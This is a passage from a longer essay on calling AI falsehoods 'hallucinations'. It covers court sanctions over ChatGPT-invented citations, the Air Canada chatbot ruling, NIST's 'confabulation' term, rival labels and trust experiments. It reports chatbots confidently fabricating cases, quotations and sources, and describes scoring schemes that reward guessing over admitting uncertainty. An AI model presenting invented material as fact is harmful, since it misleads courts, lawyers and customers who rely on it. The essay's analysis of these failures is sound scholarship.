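In 2023, American judges began to face lawyers who had cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. Journalists called these inventions hallucinations, and some judges and regulators adopted the word. The judge in the best-known case did not use it, and the US government's standards institute chose "confabulation" instead. The choice of word has barely changed lawyers' duties, but it can matter more to companies that must test an AI product or report its errors.

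### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, needed court decisions showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit. His firm's research service had limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine".

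The judge, P. Kevin Castel, had a record of Schwartz's requests to ChatGPT. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) recounts that Schwartz first told it to argue that bankruptcy paused the time limit, and it produced general statements to that effect but cited no cases. He then asked for case law, "specific holdings" and more cases, and "the chatbot complied by making them up".

One invented decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a docket number, a panel of three real judges and quotations from earlier cases. But the docket number belonged to another case, and one of the judges sat on a different court. The decision began as a claim over a man's death and turned into a complaint by a passenger who lost his seat on an overbooked flight. Another invented decision cited itself as a precedent. These decisions followed the format of real ones, as did the web address that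 Karpathy's network made up.

Schwartz wrote the court filing, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it on 1 March 2023 without reading any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of them. The court could not find several either, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. On 25 April he submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had generated, with a sworn statement that Schwartz had drafted. The statement did not mention that Schwartz had looked for the full *Varghese* decision and failed to find it. In late May, the lawyers admitted for the first time that the cases were fake.

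Castel punished them under Rule 11, which requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they present a legal argument to a federal court. Because he had raised the matter himself, he needed to find bad faith, not just poor research. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith by avoiding learning the truth and misleading the court. LoDuca, for example, had asked for more time by falsely claiming to be on vacation. If they had owned up in March or April, Castel wrote, the record "would look quite different". He imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to Mata and to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion.

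Castel called the decisions "fake", "bogus" and "non-existent", and the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish". He wrote that ChatGPT had "fabricated" the cases. The word "hallucination" does not appear in the body of his order. He did not need it, because a court clerk can check whether a decision exists without a theory of how the program produced the text.

Other people applied the term "hallucination" to the case. Before Castel ruled, the trade publication Legal Dive discussed it in an article with a section headed "Hallucinations". Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database of court decisions, now lists the fake cases in a column called "Nature of Hallucination".

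### A Texas filing rule and the Chief Justice's report

Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, used the word about three weeks before Castel's ruling, when the *Mata* case was already in the news. He ordered every lawyer appearing before him to certify either that AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a human had checked whatever it had drafted. CBS News' *Texas judge bans filings solely created by AI* quotes his reason, that AI platforms are "prone to hallucinations and bias". Starr explained that when they hallucinate, "they make stuff up — even quotes and citations". A Fortune headline used the phrase on 31 May (Meyer, 2023, *‘Prone to hallucinations and bias’*).

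Starr uses "hallucinations" to justify his order, but not to define what lawyers have to do. According to Hunton's *Will Mandatory Generative AI Use Certifications Become The Norm In Legal Filings?*, he would strike any filing without a certificate, and lawyers remained responsible under Rule 11 for everything they signed. The certificate would have been the same if he had written "false citations" instead. His other objection, quoted by The Texas Lawbook, was unrelated to hallucination. He said that lawyers swear an oath to set aside their prejudices, while the people who program AI do not.

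A court rule can also address false citations without mentioning AI. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a recent change to one American state's court rules, under which filings must verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". This wording covers a case invented by a chatbot, a case invented by a lawyer and a real case cited with the wrong volume number. Under Starr's certificate, a lawyer who has not used AI only has to say so. The duties differ because only Starr's rule mentions AI, and neither duty depends on the word "hallucination".

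The US Chief Justice, John Roberts, used the word in his year-end report for 2023. In a passage reprinted by Above the Law (2024), he wrote that AI had made headlines for "a shortcoming known as 'hallucination,' which caused the lawyers" who used it to cite non-existent cases. This is the clearest example of a court official using the word while attributing bad filings primarily to the software. Castel had described two failures, ChatGPT's invention of the cases and the lawyers' failure to check them, and punished the lawyers mainly for what they did afterwards. Roberts, however, was not deciding a case, and he added that citing non-existent cases is "always a bad idea".

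The report also welcomed AI tools that could help people who cannot afford a lawyer. The writer and lawyer Matthew Butterick asked what would happen if such a person sought bankruptcy advice and the AI "happens to hallucinate something damaging". Calling the error a hallucination does not settle whether the court is accountable for recommending the tool, the vendor for making it or the litigant for using it.

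### The Ayinde ruling

In June 2025, two English judges considered the conduct of lawyers in two unrelated cases. Dame Victoria Sharp, who heads the King's Bench Division of the High Court, delivered the judgment, *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025). She refers to "fake" cases and "false" material, and "hallucination" appears in the main text only in quotations. One is from a 2023 report by the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which defines it as what happens when a system "produces highly plausible but incorrect results".

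In the first case, a junior barrister had cited five non-existent decisions in a claim that a London council should provide temporary housing for her client. She denied using AI to prepare her list of cases. The judge who first heard the complaint could not determine whether she had, but he ordered her and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each. In Sharp's view, the barrister had either deliberately included fake cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it. Either would be contempt of court. The judges referred her to her regulator but decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because of her inexperience and questions about her training.

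The courts could therefore act without knowing whether the five cases were hallucinations. Calling a false citation a hallucination is a claim about its source, and the barrister was at fault whatever the source. ICLR's *R (Ayinde) v Haringey London Borough Council* (2025), a law-report entry for the earlier ruling, describes the subject as "fake cases" and lists a commentary entitled "This is not an AI case".

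AI was certainly involved in the second case. A man claiming £89.4 million from a bank had done his own legal research, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One fake decision was attributed to the judge handling the case. Sharp said that a deliberate deception of that kind "was always going to fail", and accepted that the solicitor had not known the citations were false.

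Sharp compared the duty to check AI research with a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work or for information from an internet search. One of a tax tribunal's suggestions for reducing the risk had been to ask the tool not to answer if it was unsure. Sharp did not think this would materially reduce the risk, and called checking against an authoritative source "the critical safeguard". A tool may be better if it declines to answer when unsure, as Tait wanted summarizing programs to do in 1982, but a lawyer using it still has a duty to look up the case.

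The duty also predates the technology. Sharp mentions a barrister who went to prison for 12 months after deliberately causing another person to put a fake authority before a court. That case did not involve AI, and the regulator's decision in it dates from 2008.

### Whether the label moved the blame

People who call these errors hallucinations often also hold the lawyer responsible for them. In *Managing AI at the coalface*, a New Law Journal article on *Ayinde*, Ahmed and Akhter write of "the age of AI hallucinations" and stress that the lawyer, not the tool, is accountable. In *Ko v Li*, a 2025 Ontario case that Sharp quotes, the judge noted that people had "dubbed" fake citations "hallucinations". He then listed the lawyer's duties, including reading cases before submitting them.

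Sharp's appendix summarizes rulings from several countries, and the outcomes seem to depend mostly on how people behaved once someone noticed the problem:

- In New York, a court declined to find bad faith where a lawyer had volunteered that she could not verify citations in a colleague's brief.
- A Canadian lawyer who admitted her mistake and apologized had to pay the extra costs it had caused and review her other files.
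- In California, lawyers who learned of two false citations removed those two and resubmitted the brief with others still in it. They had to pay, and the court also imposed sanctions on their client's case.
- A former solicitor in England who cited 25 non-existent cases denied using AI and argued that his points were sound anyway. The court struck out his appeal.

(The appendix also says that Castel fined each of the *Mata* lawyers and their firm $5,000. His order imposed one joint penalty.)

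The judge's term for the false material does not appear to have affected any of these outcomes. But the appendix is only a selection, and ruling out a small effect on penalties would require comparing similar cases with and without the word "hallucination".

The rulings also offer little evidence about the companies that make the tools. The critics Förster and Skop argue, according to LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)*, that technology companies use the metaphor to deflect responsibility. OpenAI was not a party to *Mata*, and Castel had to rule only on the lawyers' conduct. He held them responsible, but his ruling cannot show whether OpenAI escaped blame.

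*Moffatt v. Air Canada* comes closer to that question because it concerned a chatbot on a company's own website. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt booked a flight after the death of their grandmother. According to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*, the chatbot suggested Moffatt could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. Staff later said the airline did not allow this, and Moffatt claimed the $880 difference.

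According to Business Law Today, Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website. It also denied liability for what the chatbot told Moffatt. In February 2024, the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia found Air Canada liable to Moffatt for negligent misrepresentation. In the key paragraph, quoted by Low (2024) in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the tribunal wrote that Air Canada was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and said the chatbot was "just a part of" the airline's website.

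The words "in effect" indicate that the tribunal was interpreting a vague argument that Air Canada had not explained. Later accounts often say instead that the airline claimed outright that its chatbot was a legal person. The case is evidence that a company tried and failed to distance itself from its chatbot's statements, but not that the word "hallucination" helped in the attempt. The chatbot may not have been a language model, since Moffatt used it in the month that ChatGPT came out. An error in a stock answer could also have misled a customer, and the airline would have been equally liable.

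### What Charlotin's database counts

Charlotin counts decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that a party had relied on material that AI had hallucinated. Most involve fake citations. An accusation by the other side is usually not enough, but he includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and calls these "a judgment call". He does not try to track all fake citations, so the case of the imprisoned barrister would not qualify.

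| Date | Decisions listed | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The first two totals come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) and the last from the legal software company Vaquill AI, which adds that 1,492 of the 2,184 decisions were American. The list grew faster in early 2026 than in late 2025, but the pace then levelled off. These figures depend on when Charlotin learned of each decision as well as when the court made it.

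eDiscovery Today considered whether people had simply become better at spotting such cases. It doubted this, because better detection should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. That objection is weak. A judge who overlooked a fake citation in 2023 wrote no decision about it, so there is nothing for a later search to find. Judges and opposing lawyers who now know what to look for will produce more decisions even if the number of fake citations stays the same.

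For similar reasons, the total does not measure how often AI-assisted filings contain invented material. Suppose lawyers and litigants submit a million AI-assisted filings in one year, 0.5 per cent of them contain a fake citation, and courts discuss a tenth of those in their decisions. The database gains 500 cases. The next year there are two million such filings, 0.25 per cent contain a fake citation, and courts discuss 40 per cent of those. The database gains 2,000 cases, four times as many, even though the share of filings with a fake citation has halved.

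Tests of the tools themselves come closer to measuring an error rate. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools that look up documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent. But a lawyer who checks the results can catch such errors before they reach a court, so these rates do not apply to filings.

The database also relies on inferences about where the false material came from. In *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, Burton examined 342 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025. Of these, 91 per cent involved invented cases or citations, but in most the use of AI was only "implied". An Australian entry from May 2023 is also labelled "implied". The court called the authorities "fictitious" and said the man representing himself may have had help from a program such as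 ChatGPT.

In April 2023 a Brazilian lawyer asked to intervene in an electoral case and attached a fable co-written with ChatGPT. The court fined the lawyer for bad-faith litigation because electoral proceedings do not allow such interventions. The database lists the fable under "Fabricated Exhibits or Submissions", and this early entry does not mention a false citation. It does not fit the usual idea of a hallucination, because a fable is supposed to be made up. The lawyer's use of ChatGPT looks more like deliberate use of a model's ability to invent than an error.

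### NIST's choice of "confabulation"

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, used "confabulation" instead of "hallucination" as its official term. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* is a Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024 to accompany a general framework of January 2023. It lists twelve risks that are unique to, or made worse by, systems that generate text, images and other content. One is confabulation, defined as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users. NIST gives "hallucinations" and "fabrications" as colloquial names for it.

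NIST says in a footnote that "some commenters" objected to the colloquial names "hallucination" and "fabrication" because they anthropomorphize AI. NIST treats anthropomorphizing as a risk in itself and covers it in a separate entry on its list. By this reasoning, Castel's verb "fabricated" would also be unsuitable. NIST gives no evidence in the footnote that either name misleads people, and does not explain why "confabulation", itself a psychiatric term, avoids the same objection.

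NIST's fuller definition, two pages later, also includes output that diverges "from the prompts or other input" and output that contradicts what the system generated earlier in the same context. It therefore covers faithfulness as well as factuality. The summary that correctly adds "2016" to the article about the London mayoral election is not a confabulation under the short definition, because the year is right, but it could be under the longer one if adding something counts as diverging from the input.

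Definitions from legal bodies are closer to NIST's short version. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's definition requires an "incorrect" result. In 2025, the tribunal that had decided *Moffatt* said hallucinations occur when AI "generates false or misleading results". The people in the 2025 dispute had cited ten decisions, nine of which did not exist, and had given their source as a "Conversation with Copilot", Microsoft's chatbot. An invented court decision is a hallucination under all these definitions, which helps explain why judges have had little reason to argue about the term.

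NIST also notes that false content is mostly a problem in text, and that in images, audio and video the "creative generation of non-factual content can be a desired behavior". This is close to the distinction between hallucination as an error and hallucination as a method, although NIST has no separate name for the wanted kind. HITRUST, which publishes security standards, uses a different word for each kind. Its draft AI security requirements address "confabulation", which it considers almost always undesired, but not "hallucination", which it calls "often a feature—not a bug". HITRUST cites NIST for this distinction, but NIST presents the words as two names for one problem.

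Following the Profile is voluntary. Its suggested actions fall under four headings: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (identify the risks of a particular use), measure (test for them) and manage (respond to what the tests find). One action is to review and verify the sources and citations in a system's output, before release and during use. Sharp requires much the same check of lawyers, while NIST addresses the organizations that build and deploy the systems. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance blog, makes the voluntary guidance sound like an obligation when it tells financial firms that without a programme for testing confabulation they are missing "a documented NIST expectation".

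The definition matters when a contract or certification scheme turns the suggestion into an obligation. Suppose a hospital buys software that summarizes patients' notes, and the contract requires the vendor to report every confabulation. A summary correctly states that a patient is allergic to penicillin, but the notes given to the software do not mention the allergy. The vendor would have nothing to report under NIST's short definition, but probably would under the longer one. The hospital would want to know, since the software might add a false allergy next time. If the contract said "hallucination" without defining it, the vendor could cite the Cambridge Dictionary in support of its reading, and the hospital could cite the survey by Ji and colleagues.

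## Whether the word misleads people

A court or a standards body can define "hallucination" before using it, but people who read in a newspaper that a chatbot hallucinated usually have to guess what that means, and critics believe many guess wrong. In the critics' view, the word suggests that a program perceives things, that its errors are rare lapses, or that nobody in particular is responsible for them. Some psychiatrists also worry about its effect on patients. Critics have proposed at least a dozen other names, several of which have similar problems.

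### Perception and stigma

The psychiatrist Søren Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo, who directs a humanities computing centre in Denmark, wrote the editorial "False Responses From Artificial Intelligence Models Are Not Hallucinations". According to the Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*, they consider the term imprecise and potentially stigmatizing.

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argue in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that the term is imprecise given its clinical definition. A language model has no sensory experiences, so it cannot mistake one for reality. They write that it is "making things up", which is a different process from seeing something that is not there.

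The argument shows that the clinical definition of "hallucination" does not fit a chatbot, but it does not show that people who use the word think it does. The biological definition of "virus" does not fit a computer virus either. In computing, "virus" is a dead metaphor, one that people use without thinking of its original meaning, and dead metaphors mislead few people. Shevlin made a similar point in the dispute over the AP Stylebook.

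"Hallucination" may not be quite a dead metaphor, however, because the older meaning is still in daily use. In a psychiatric clinic where software drafts the notes, a remark that there were hallucinations in Tuesday's summary could refer to the patient or to the software. The risk of confusion is smaller in a news story about a chatbot and a fake court case, where the context makes the meaning fairly clear.

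Even some critics accept that most people understand the term. Smith and colleagues list "commonly understood" as one of its advantages but give no survey figures. AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?* attributes a similar statement about academics and the public to the radiologist Rajesh Bhayana. Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, want to abandon the word but write only that it may mislead "if taken too literally". Measuring how many people take it literally would require surveys or experiments.

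Østergaard and Nielbo prefer more specific labels, such as "non sequitur" or "hasty generalization", for responses that the input or the training data do not justify. They expect these to help people understand how errors arise. The labels suit some errors in this history. The translation about a football player does not follow from a sentence about an unpleasant situation, and GPT-4's choice of "Presley" as the surname of a lesser-known Elvis looks like a hasty generalization. An invented court case is harder to label this way, because a reader who finds that the case does not exist still cannot tell what went wrong inside the model.

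The argument about stigma is that people who often hear "hallucination" in stories about unreliable machines may start to think of patients who hallucinate as unreliable too. *A Call to Address AI “Hallucinations”* (Hatem, Simmons and Thornton, 2023) proposes "AI misinformation" for this reason. Thornton had also recommended "confabulation", which "avoids further stigmatization of both AI and persons who experience hallucinations", according to a passage AuntMinnie quotes.

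But confabulation is also a symptom. Smith and colleagues list dementia, schizophrenia and traumatic brain injury among the conditions in which it occurs. If the association with faulty machines harms patients, the new name could shift the harm to a different group, many of whom have dementia and are less able to object. The term "AI misinformation" avoids this problem because it doesn't name a symptom.

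Hatem and colleagues fear that the word stigmatizes AI systems, which is a separate concern from harm to patients. Such stigma would presumably make people trust the systems less, while other critics fear that the word makes people trust them too much. Both effects could occur in different readers. To test for harm to patients, a researcher would have to give people articles with and without the word and then ask them about patients, for example whether they would rely on a colleague who hears voices.

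### Gap-filling and "confabulation"

Smith and colleagues prefer "confabulation" because it describes how a false statement arises. A person who confabulates fills a gap in memory from knowledge, expectations and context, without recognizing the result as false. A language model that lacks a fact likewise produces an answer from learned patterns. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday.

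Smith and colleagues also claim that "confabulation" does not imply consciousness. This is doubtful, since they define it as producing a false memory, and the people who do so are conscious. They also compare language models to the left half of a brain whose right half is damaged, and suggest that human supervisors could act as the right half. They say they do not mean to humanize the models, but this comparison is more detailed than anything the word "hallucination" implies.

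Berberette and colleagues take more from psychology. They propose six terms, including "source amnesia", "suggestibility" and "cognitive dissonance", and argue that different errors need different remedies. Their example of source amnesia is a model that described detritivores (animals that eat dead matter) and, when asked for a source, cited and summarized a paper that does not exist. In people, source amnesia means remembering a fact but forgetting where it came from, whereas the model may never have learned the fact from a single source. They define confabulation in a language model as a misleading output produced "with the intention of accurately fulfilling the user's prompt". Unlike the usual definition of a machine hallucination, this attributes an intention to the model.

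In a newer proposal, *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) keep both psychiatric words. They use "confabulation" for the false statements of chatbots and "hallucination" for the errors of speech-recognition programs such as OpenAI's Whisper, which turns recordings into text. If Whisper inserts words that nobody spoke, the error resembles hearing a voice when there is none.

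De Boer and colleagues point out further similarities between Whisper's hallucinations and those of people who hear voices. Whisper is more likely to invent words when the recording is silent or the speaker is unclear, and people are more likely to hear voices when their hearing is poor. Both kinds of hallucination can be repetitive and threatening. In one study they cite, 38 per cent of Whisper's hallucinations contained something harmful, and half of those involved violence or death. But they attribute Whisper's violent content to patterns in its training data, not to fear or a misattributed inner voice, and describe the analogy as "functional rather than experiential".

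Their distinction answers part of the objection about perception. A program that transcribes silence as a sentence comes close to the clinical idea of a perception without a stimulus. If it transcribes a mumbled word incorrectly, the error is closer to Esquirol's illusion. By the same reasoning, "hallucination" would suit the captioning program that added a bench to a photograph, since it also had a kind of sensory input, but not a chatbot that answers a typed question from what it learned in training.

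"Confabulation" also has more than one meaning in AI research. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* limits it to claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, where "arbitrary" means that irrelevant details, such as the random numbers used to choose words, can change the answer. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. The paper distinguishes this fault from repeating a common misconception and calls it "unhelpful" to put them in one category.

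The narrow definition makes the error easier to test for. One can ask the same question several times, group the answers by meaning and calculate

semantic entropy = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of answers in each group. If five of ten answers name G12C and five name G12D, the entropy is about 0.69. If all ten agree, it is zero. A high value warns that the model is guessing, even when the user does not know the correct answer. But a model that named G12D every time would also score zero, so the test would miss a consistent error.

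De Boer and colleagues similarly say that a model repeating an error from its training data is misinformed, not confabulating. NIST's short definition covers any false content stated with confidence. A model that always repeats the same popular myth is therefore confabulating by NIST's definition but not by the other two. If people replaced "hallucination" with "confabulation", they would still have to ask which definition someone meant.

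### Indifference to truth and "bullshit"

Bergstrom and Ogbunu prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" but reject both, because doctors use them for signs that something has gone wrong in a person's mind. They argue in Undark that a chatbot that gives the population of Mars as 2.5 billion is working as designed, because its makers built it to produce plausible replies. It guesses when its training data does not contain the answer.

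They prefer "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used for statements made without caring whether they are true. This differs from lying, because a liar knows the truth and tries to lead people away from it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater proposed the same word in 2024. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026), their reason is that a model is indifferent to truth and does not misperceive anything.

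Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish "hard" bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead people about what one is doing, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. They are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind and more tentative about the hard kind, because it depends on whether a program can have intentions. One objection is that a program cannot be indifferent to truth in the way a person can. A rock also lacks concern for truth, but we don't call it a bullshitter. They reply that a rock does not produce sentences that look like claims.

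Bergstrom and Ogbunu answer the objection differently. They say that bullshit requires intention, but that the intention can belong to the designers, if they build a system to impress people without taking care that its statements are true. This makes the word an accusation against a company, which requires evidence about that company. A developer that trained its chatbot to express uncertainty would be less guilty of bullshit than one that rewarded confident guesses, even if both chatbots made the same mistake about Mars.

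Some evidence counts against the view that language models are completely indifferent to truth. Müller and colleagues cite research from 2022 in which larger models could assess their own answers and were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Such models have usable information about which of their answers are likely to be true, which would be hard to explain if their output had no connection with truth beyond sounding right.

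Still, Frankfurt's bullshitter may know the truth. A salesman who knows that a car has a faulty gearbox can praise its engine without thinking about the gearbox. So it matters whether a model's information affects its replies. Müller and colleagues note that calibration concerns a model's internal probabilities, which the user may not learn.

Training can change this. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes hallucination as an "unintended outcome" of how developers train and score models, rather than an inherent deficiency. When a test gives a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 30 per cent chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by guessing. If a wrong answer costs a point, the same guess loses 0.4 points on average (0.3 − 0.7), so abstaining is better. The result supports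 Bergstrom and Ogbunu's complaint about design choices, but it weakens the claim that all language models must be indifferent to truth. A system that decides whether to answer based on how likely it is to be right takes truth into account, whether or not it can be said to care about it.

"Bullshit" also cannot replace "hallucination" in the sense of an error, because it applies to true statements too. If a chatbot states without regard for truth that Paris is the capital of France, the reply is still bullshit by Frankfurt's definition. A lawyer with ten citations from ChatGPT needs to know which are false. Labeling all ten bullshit gives the lawyer a good reason to check them all but does not identify the false ones.

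Pearson considers this breadth an advantage. In his view, "hallucination" presents false output as an exception in a system that otherwise reports reality, while "bullshit" describes everything a chatbot writes. He suggests reviving the equally broad meaning from image research. This would correctly remind people that the same process produces true and false answers, but it would leave them without a word for the false ones, which users most need to find.

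### A mirage, a glitch or undesirable output

Anna Mills and Nate Angell propose "mirage" instead of "hallucination". The notes for a Tech Humanist Show podcast episode about the proposal describe "mirage" as a metaphor that "empowers human users and encourages critical thinking", rather than making the technology seem almost sentient.

A mirage is a real optical effect. On a hot road, light from the sky bends in the warm air near the ground and makes the road ahead look wet. A camera records the same shimmer, and a driver makes a mistake only by taking it for water. Similarly, the text of an invented court decision really does appear on a lawyer's screen, and the mistake is to take it for a precedent. The mirage metaphor doesn't require the machine to have a mind, and it fits Ji and colleagues' comparison of the reader to a hallucinating patient.

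However, no one is responsible for a mirage, while a company chooses how to train its chatbot and what to promise customers. People who say "mirage" could therefore blame the user too much. Also, a clearly false summary is faulty even if no reader believes it.

Emily Bender and Nanna Inie have suggested "undesirable output", which avoids metaphor but covers too much. An insult, a dull poem and a correct recipe in the wrong language are all undesirable, but they need not contain a false statement. The phrase also doesn't specify who must find the output undesirable. Schwartz, the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*, wanted a decision that supported his argument, so a nonexistent one was desirable to him until someone tried to look it up.

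Naomi Klein (2023), in *AI machines aren't 'hallucinating'. But their makers are*, asked why people did not call the errors something blunter, such as "algorithmic junk" or "glitches". "Junk" does not imply a mind and is hard to mistake for praise. "Glitch" usually means a brief malfunction, so it presents the errors as accidents, which Bergstrom and Ogbunu deny they are. Companies might prefer "glitch" to "hallucination" in their public statements.

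Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI 'Hallucinates'*, lists "data-driven fabrication", "model confabulation" and "factual inconsistency" as alternatives. "Factual inconsistency" is the most neutral, but it would not cover the "2016" in the summary about the London mayoral election, because that year is correct. "Unsupported by the source" is longer but describes this error exactly.

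### Whether the industry benefits

Klein mainly complained that the word serves the people who build and promote AI. Simon Fraser University's *‘Glosslighting’ the public* (2026) presents a similar argument from a study in the journal *AI and Ethics*. The researchers use "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslighting", for jargon that manipulates how the public understands AI. They say "AI hallucinations" makes a false statement sound like a simple human mistake rather than a systemic error for which a company should be accountable.

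Marwala makes the same point about companies. He also thinks the word mystifies the problem by making it sound like an uncontrollable fault in an emerging consciousness, and that this keeps people from discussing real causes such as incomplete training data. It is doubtful that the word has this effect on specialists. Raunak and colleagues called the errors hallucinations and traced many of them to particular bad sentence pairs, and Kalai and colleagues used the word in the title of a mathematical account of their causes. Marwala's claim could still be true of the public.

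The word "hallucination" is older than the industry that benefits from it, so marketers did not invent it. This is the usual reply to the charge that companies use the word out of self-interest, but it does not establish why they use it now.

*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a philosophical paper about glosslighting, accepts the older history but argues that later persisting with misleading terms "amounts to a form of wilful disregard". OpenAI, for example, kept using "hallucination" after warning that it could mislead people, but it may have done so only because readers of technical reports knew the word.

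Nicholas Vincent, who worked on the Simon Fraser study, goes further and calls the language of AI "intentionally confusing". To support that claim about "hallucination", one would want evidence that a company chose the word deliberately, such as an internal message in which it prefers "hallucination" to "false statement" because it sounds more forgivable. The study's list of suspect terms is also broad. It includes "the cloud", "responsible AI", "existential risk" and "bias", the last because it can make a social problem look like a technical one. The industry's critics use some of these terms as often as its promoters do. Journalists, for instance, used "bias" when they criticized PULSE for turning Barack Obama white.

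Companies also use "hallucination" to warn people. Meta put it in the notice that accompanied every answer from Galactica. Klein quotes Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, as saying "No one in the field has yet solved the hallucination problems". Pichai was admitting a general defect rather than an occasional slip, though he also shifted attention from Google to the whole field.

A rival name could serve commercial purposes too. Smith and colleagues recommend more faithful terms partly to help "build trust and drive adoption" of language models. That aim is proper in medicine, where a useful tool might help patients, but whether a word helps to sell a product does not show whether it is accurate.

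### What experiments have measured

Most of these arguments include predictions about readers that an experiment could test. A researcher could show everyone the same chatbot answer citing a fake court case, then randomly assign them to be told that the chatbot had "hallucinated" the case, "made up" the case or "cited a case that does not exist". Participants would then rate how much they trusted the chatbot and how much they blamed its maker. They would also get a second answer, which they could choose to check. Any difference between the groups would come from the wording. A brief search found no such experiment, though one may exist.

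Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, did something close to it for product descriptions. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two drones or two shopping assistants, and wrote a humanlike description and a plain one for each product, both under 80 words. Participants saw one randomly assigned product of each pair described in humanlike language and the other in plain language. They then chose the product they would be more likely to trust, or the one they thought would give its users better output. Some participants answered both questions.

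Across two surveys with 954 people in total, participants were no more likely overall to choose the humanlike descriptions. Many gave other reasons for their choices, such as how much was at stake if the product failed. These results are evidence against the simple claim that humanlike language makes people trust AI.

The results for particular kinds of wording are less consistent. Inie and colleagues distinguished four kinds, which describe a machine as thinking or perceiving, as acting independently, as having a biological part such as a neuron, or as communicating. "Hallucinate" would belong to the first kind. The first survey used that kind of wording for two pairs of products. The table shows how often participants said they would trust one product in a pair over the other, depending on its description. The percentages are calculated from the paper's reported counts.

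| Product | Kind of humanlike wording | Chosen when described in humanlike terms | Chosen when described plainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| reCommender, a recommendation system | Thinking | 74% | 58% |
| MonAI Maker, a personal assistant | Thinking | 61% | 50% |
| HaulIT, an autonomous vehicle | Acting | 57% | 54% |

In the two pairs with words about thinking, participants picked the humanlike description in 363 of 642 choices, or 56.5 per cent. If the wording made no difference, the share would be about 50 per cent, and a gap this large would occur by chance in only about one in a thousand surveys. For the question about better output, the figure was 55 per cent. In their second survey, Inie and colleagues assigned the kinds of wording to different products to avoid reading too much into one set of results. They concluded that the type of product, combined with the kind of wording, seemed to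 matter more than humanlike language in general.

These figures do not carry over easily to "hallucination". The descriptions advertised what a product could do, and participants never saw one fail. A humanlike word might raise trust when it describes an ability but lower it when it describes a fault. An experimenter would also need about 900 readers for each label to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as 6.5 percentage points.

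Other experiments show that messages about AI can change what people believe. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) tested short videos that presented language models as companions, tools or machines. People who saw the companion video judged the models to have more developed cognitive and emotional capacities than the other participants did. The tool and machine videos affected attitudes such as trust, but not beliefs about mental capacities. If single words work the same way, a humanlike term could strengthen a belief in machine minds that a plain term would not remove. But a video conveys far more than a word, and "companion" suggests friendship, which "hallucination" does not.

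The wording of an answer can also affect how much people trust it. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When its replies began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but…", participants had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. Readers see such a phrase before they rely on the particular answer it applies to. They cannot work out which answers to doubt just from hearing that chatbots hallucinate.

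*Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots should apologize, compared reactions to three types of error, which it called factual, bias and hallucination. The researchers sorted participants' comments by theme:

| Theme of comment | Factual error | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of trust | 9.2% | 17.5% |
| Trust depends on how the AI performs in future | 11.8% | 20.1% |
| The user's own input caused the error | 11.8% | 4.1% |

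The comparison in the table cannot isolate the effect of the name, because the errors were different too. People were harder on hallucinations than on factual errors and less inclined to blame themselves for them, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the word led people to excuse the machine. But this may be because an invented fact is worse than an outdated one, whatever it is called.

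### What users notice

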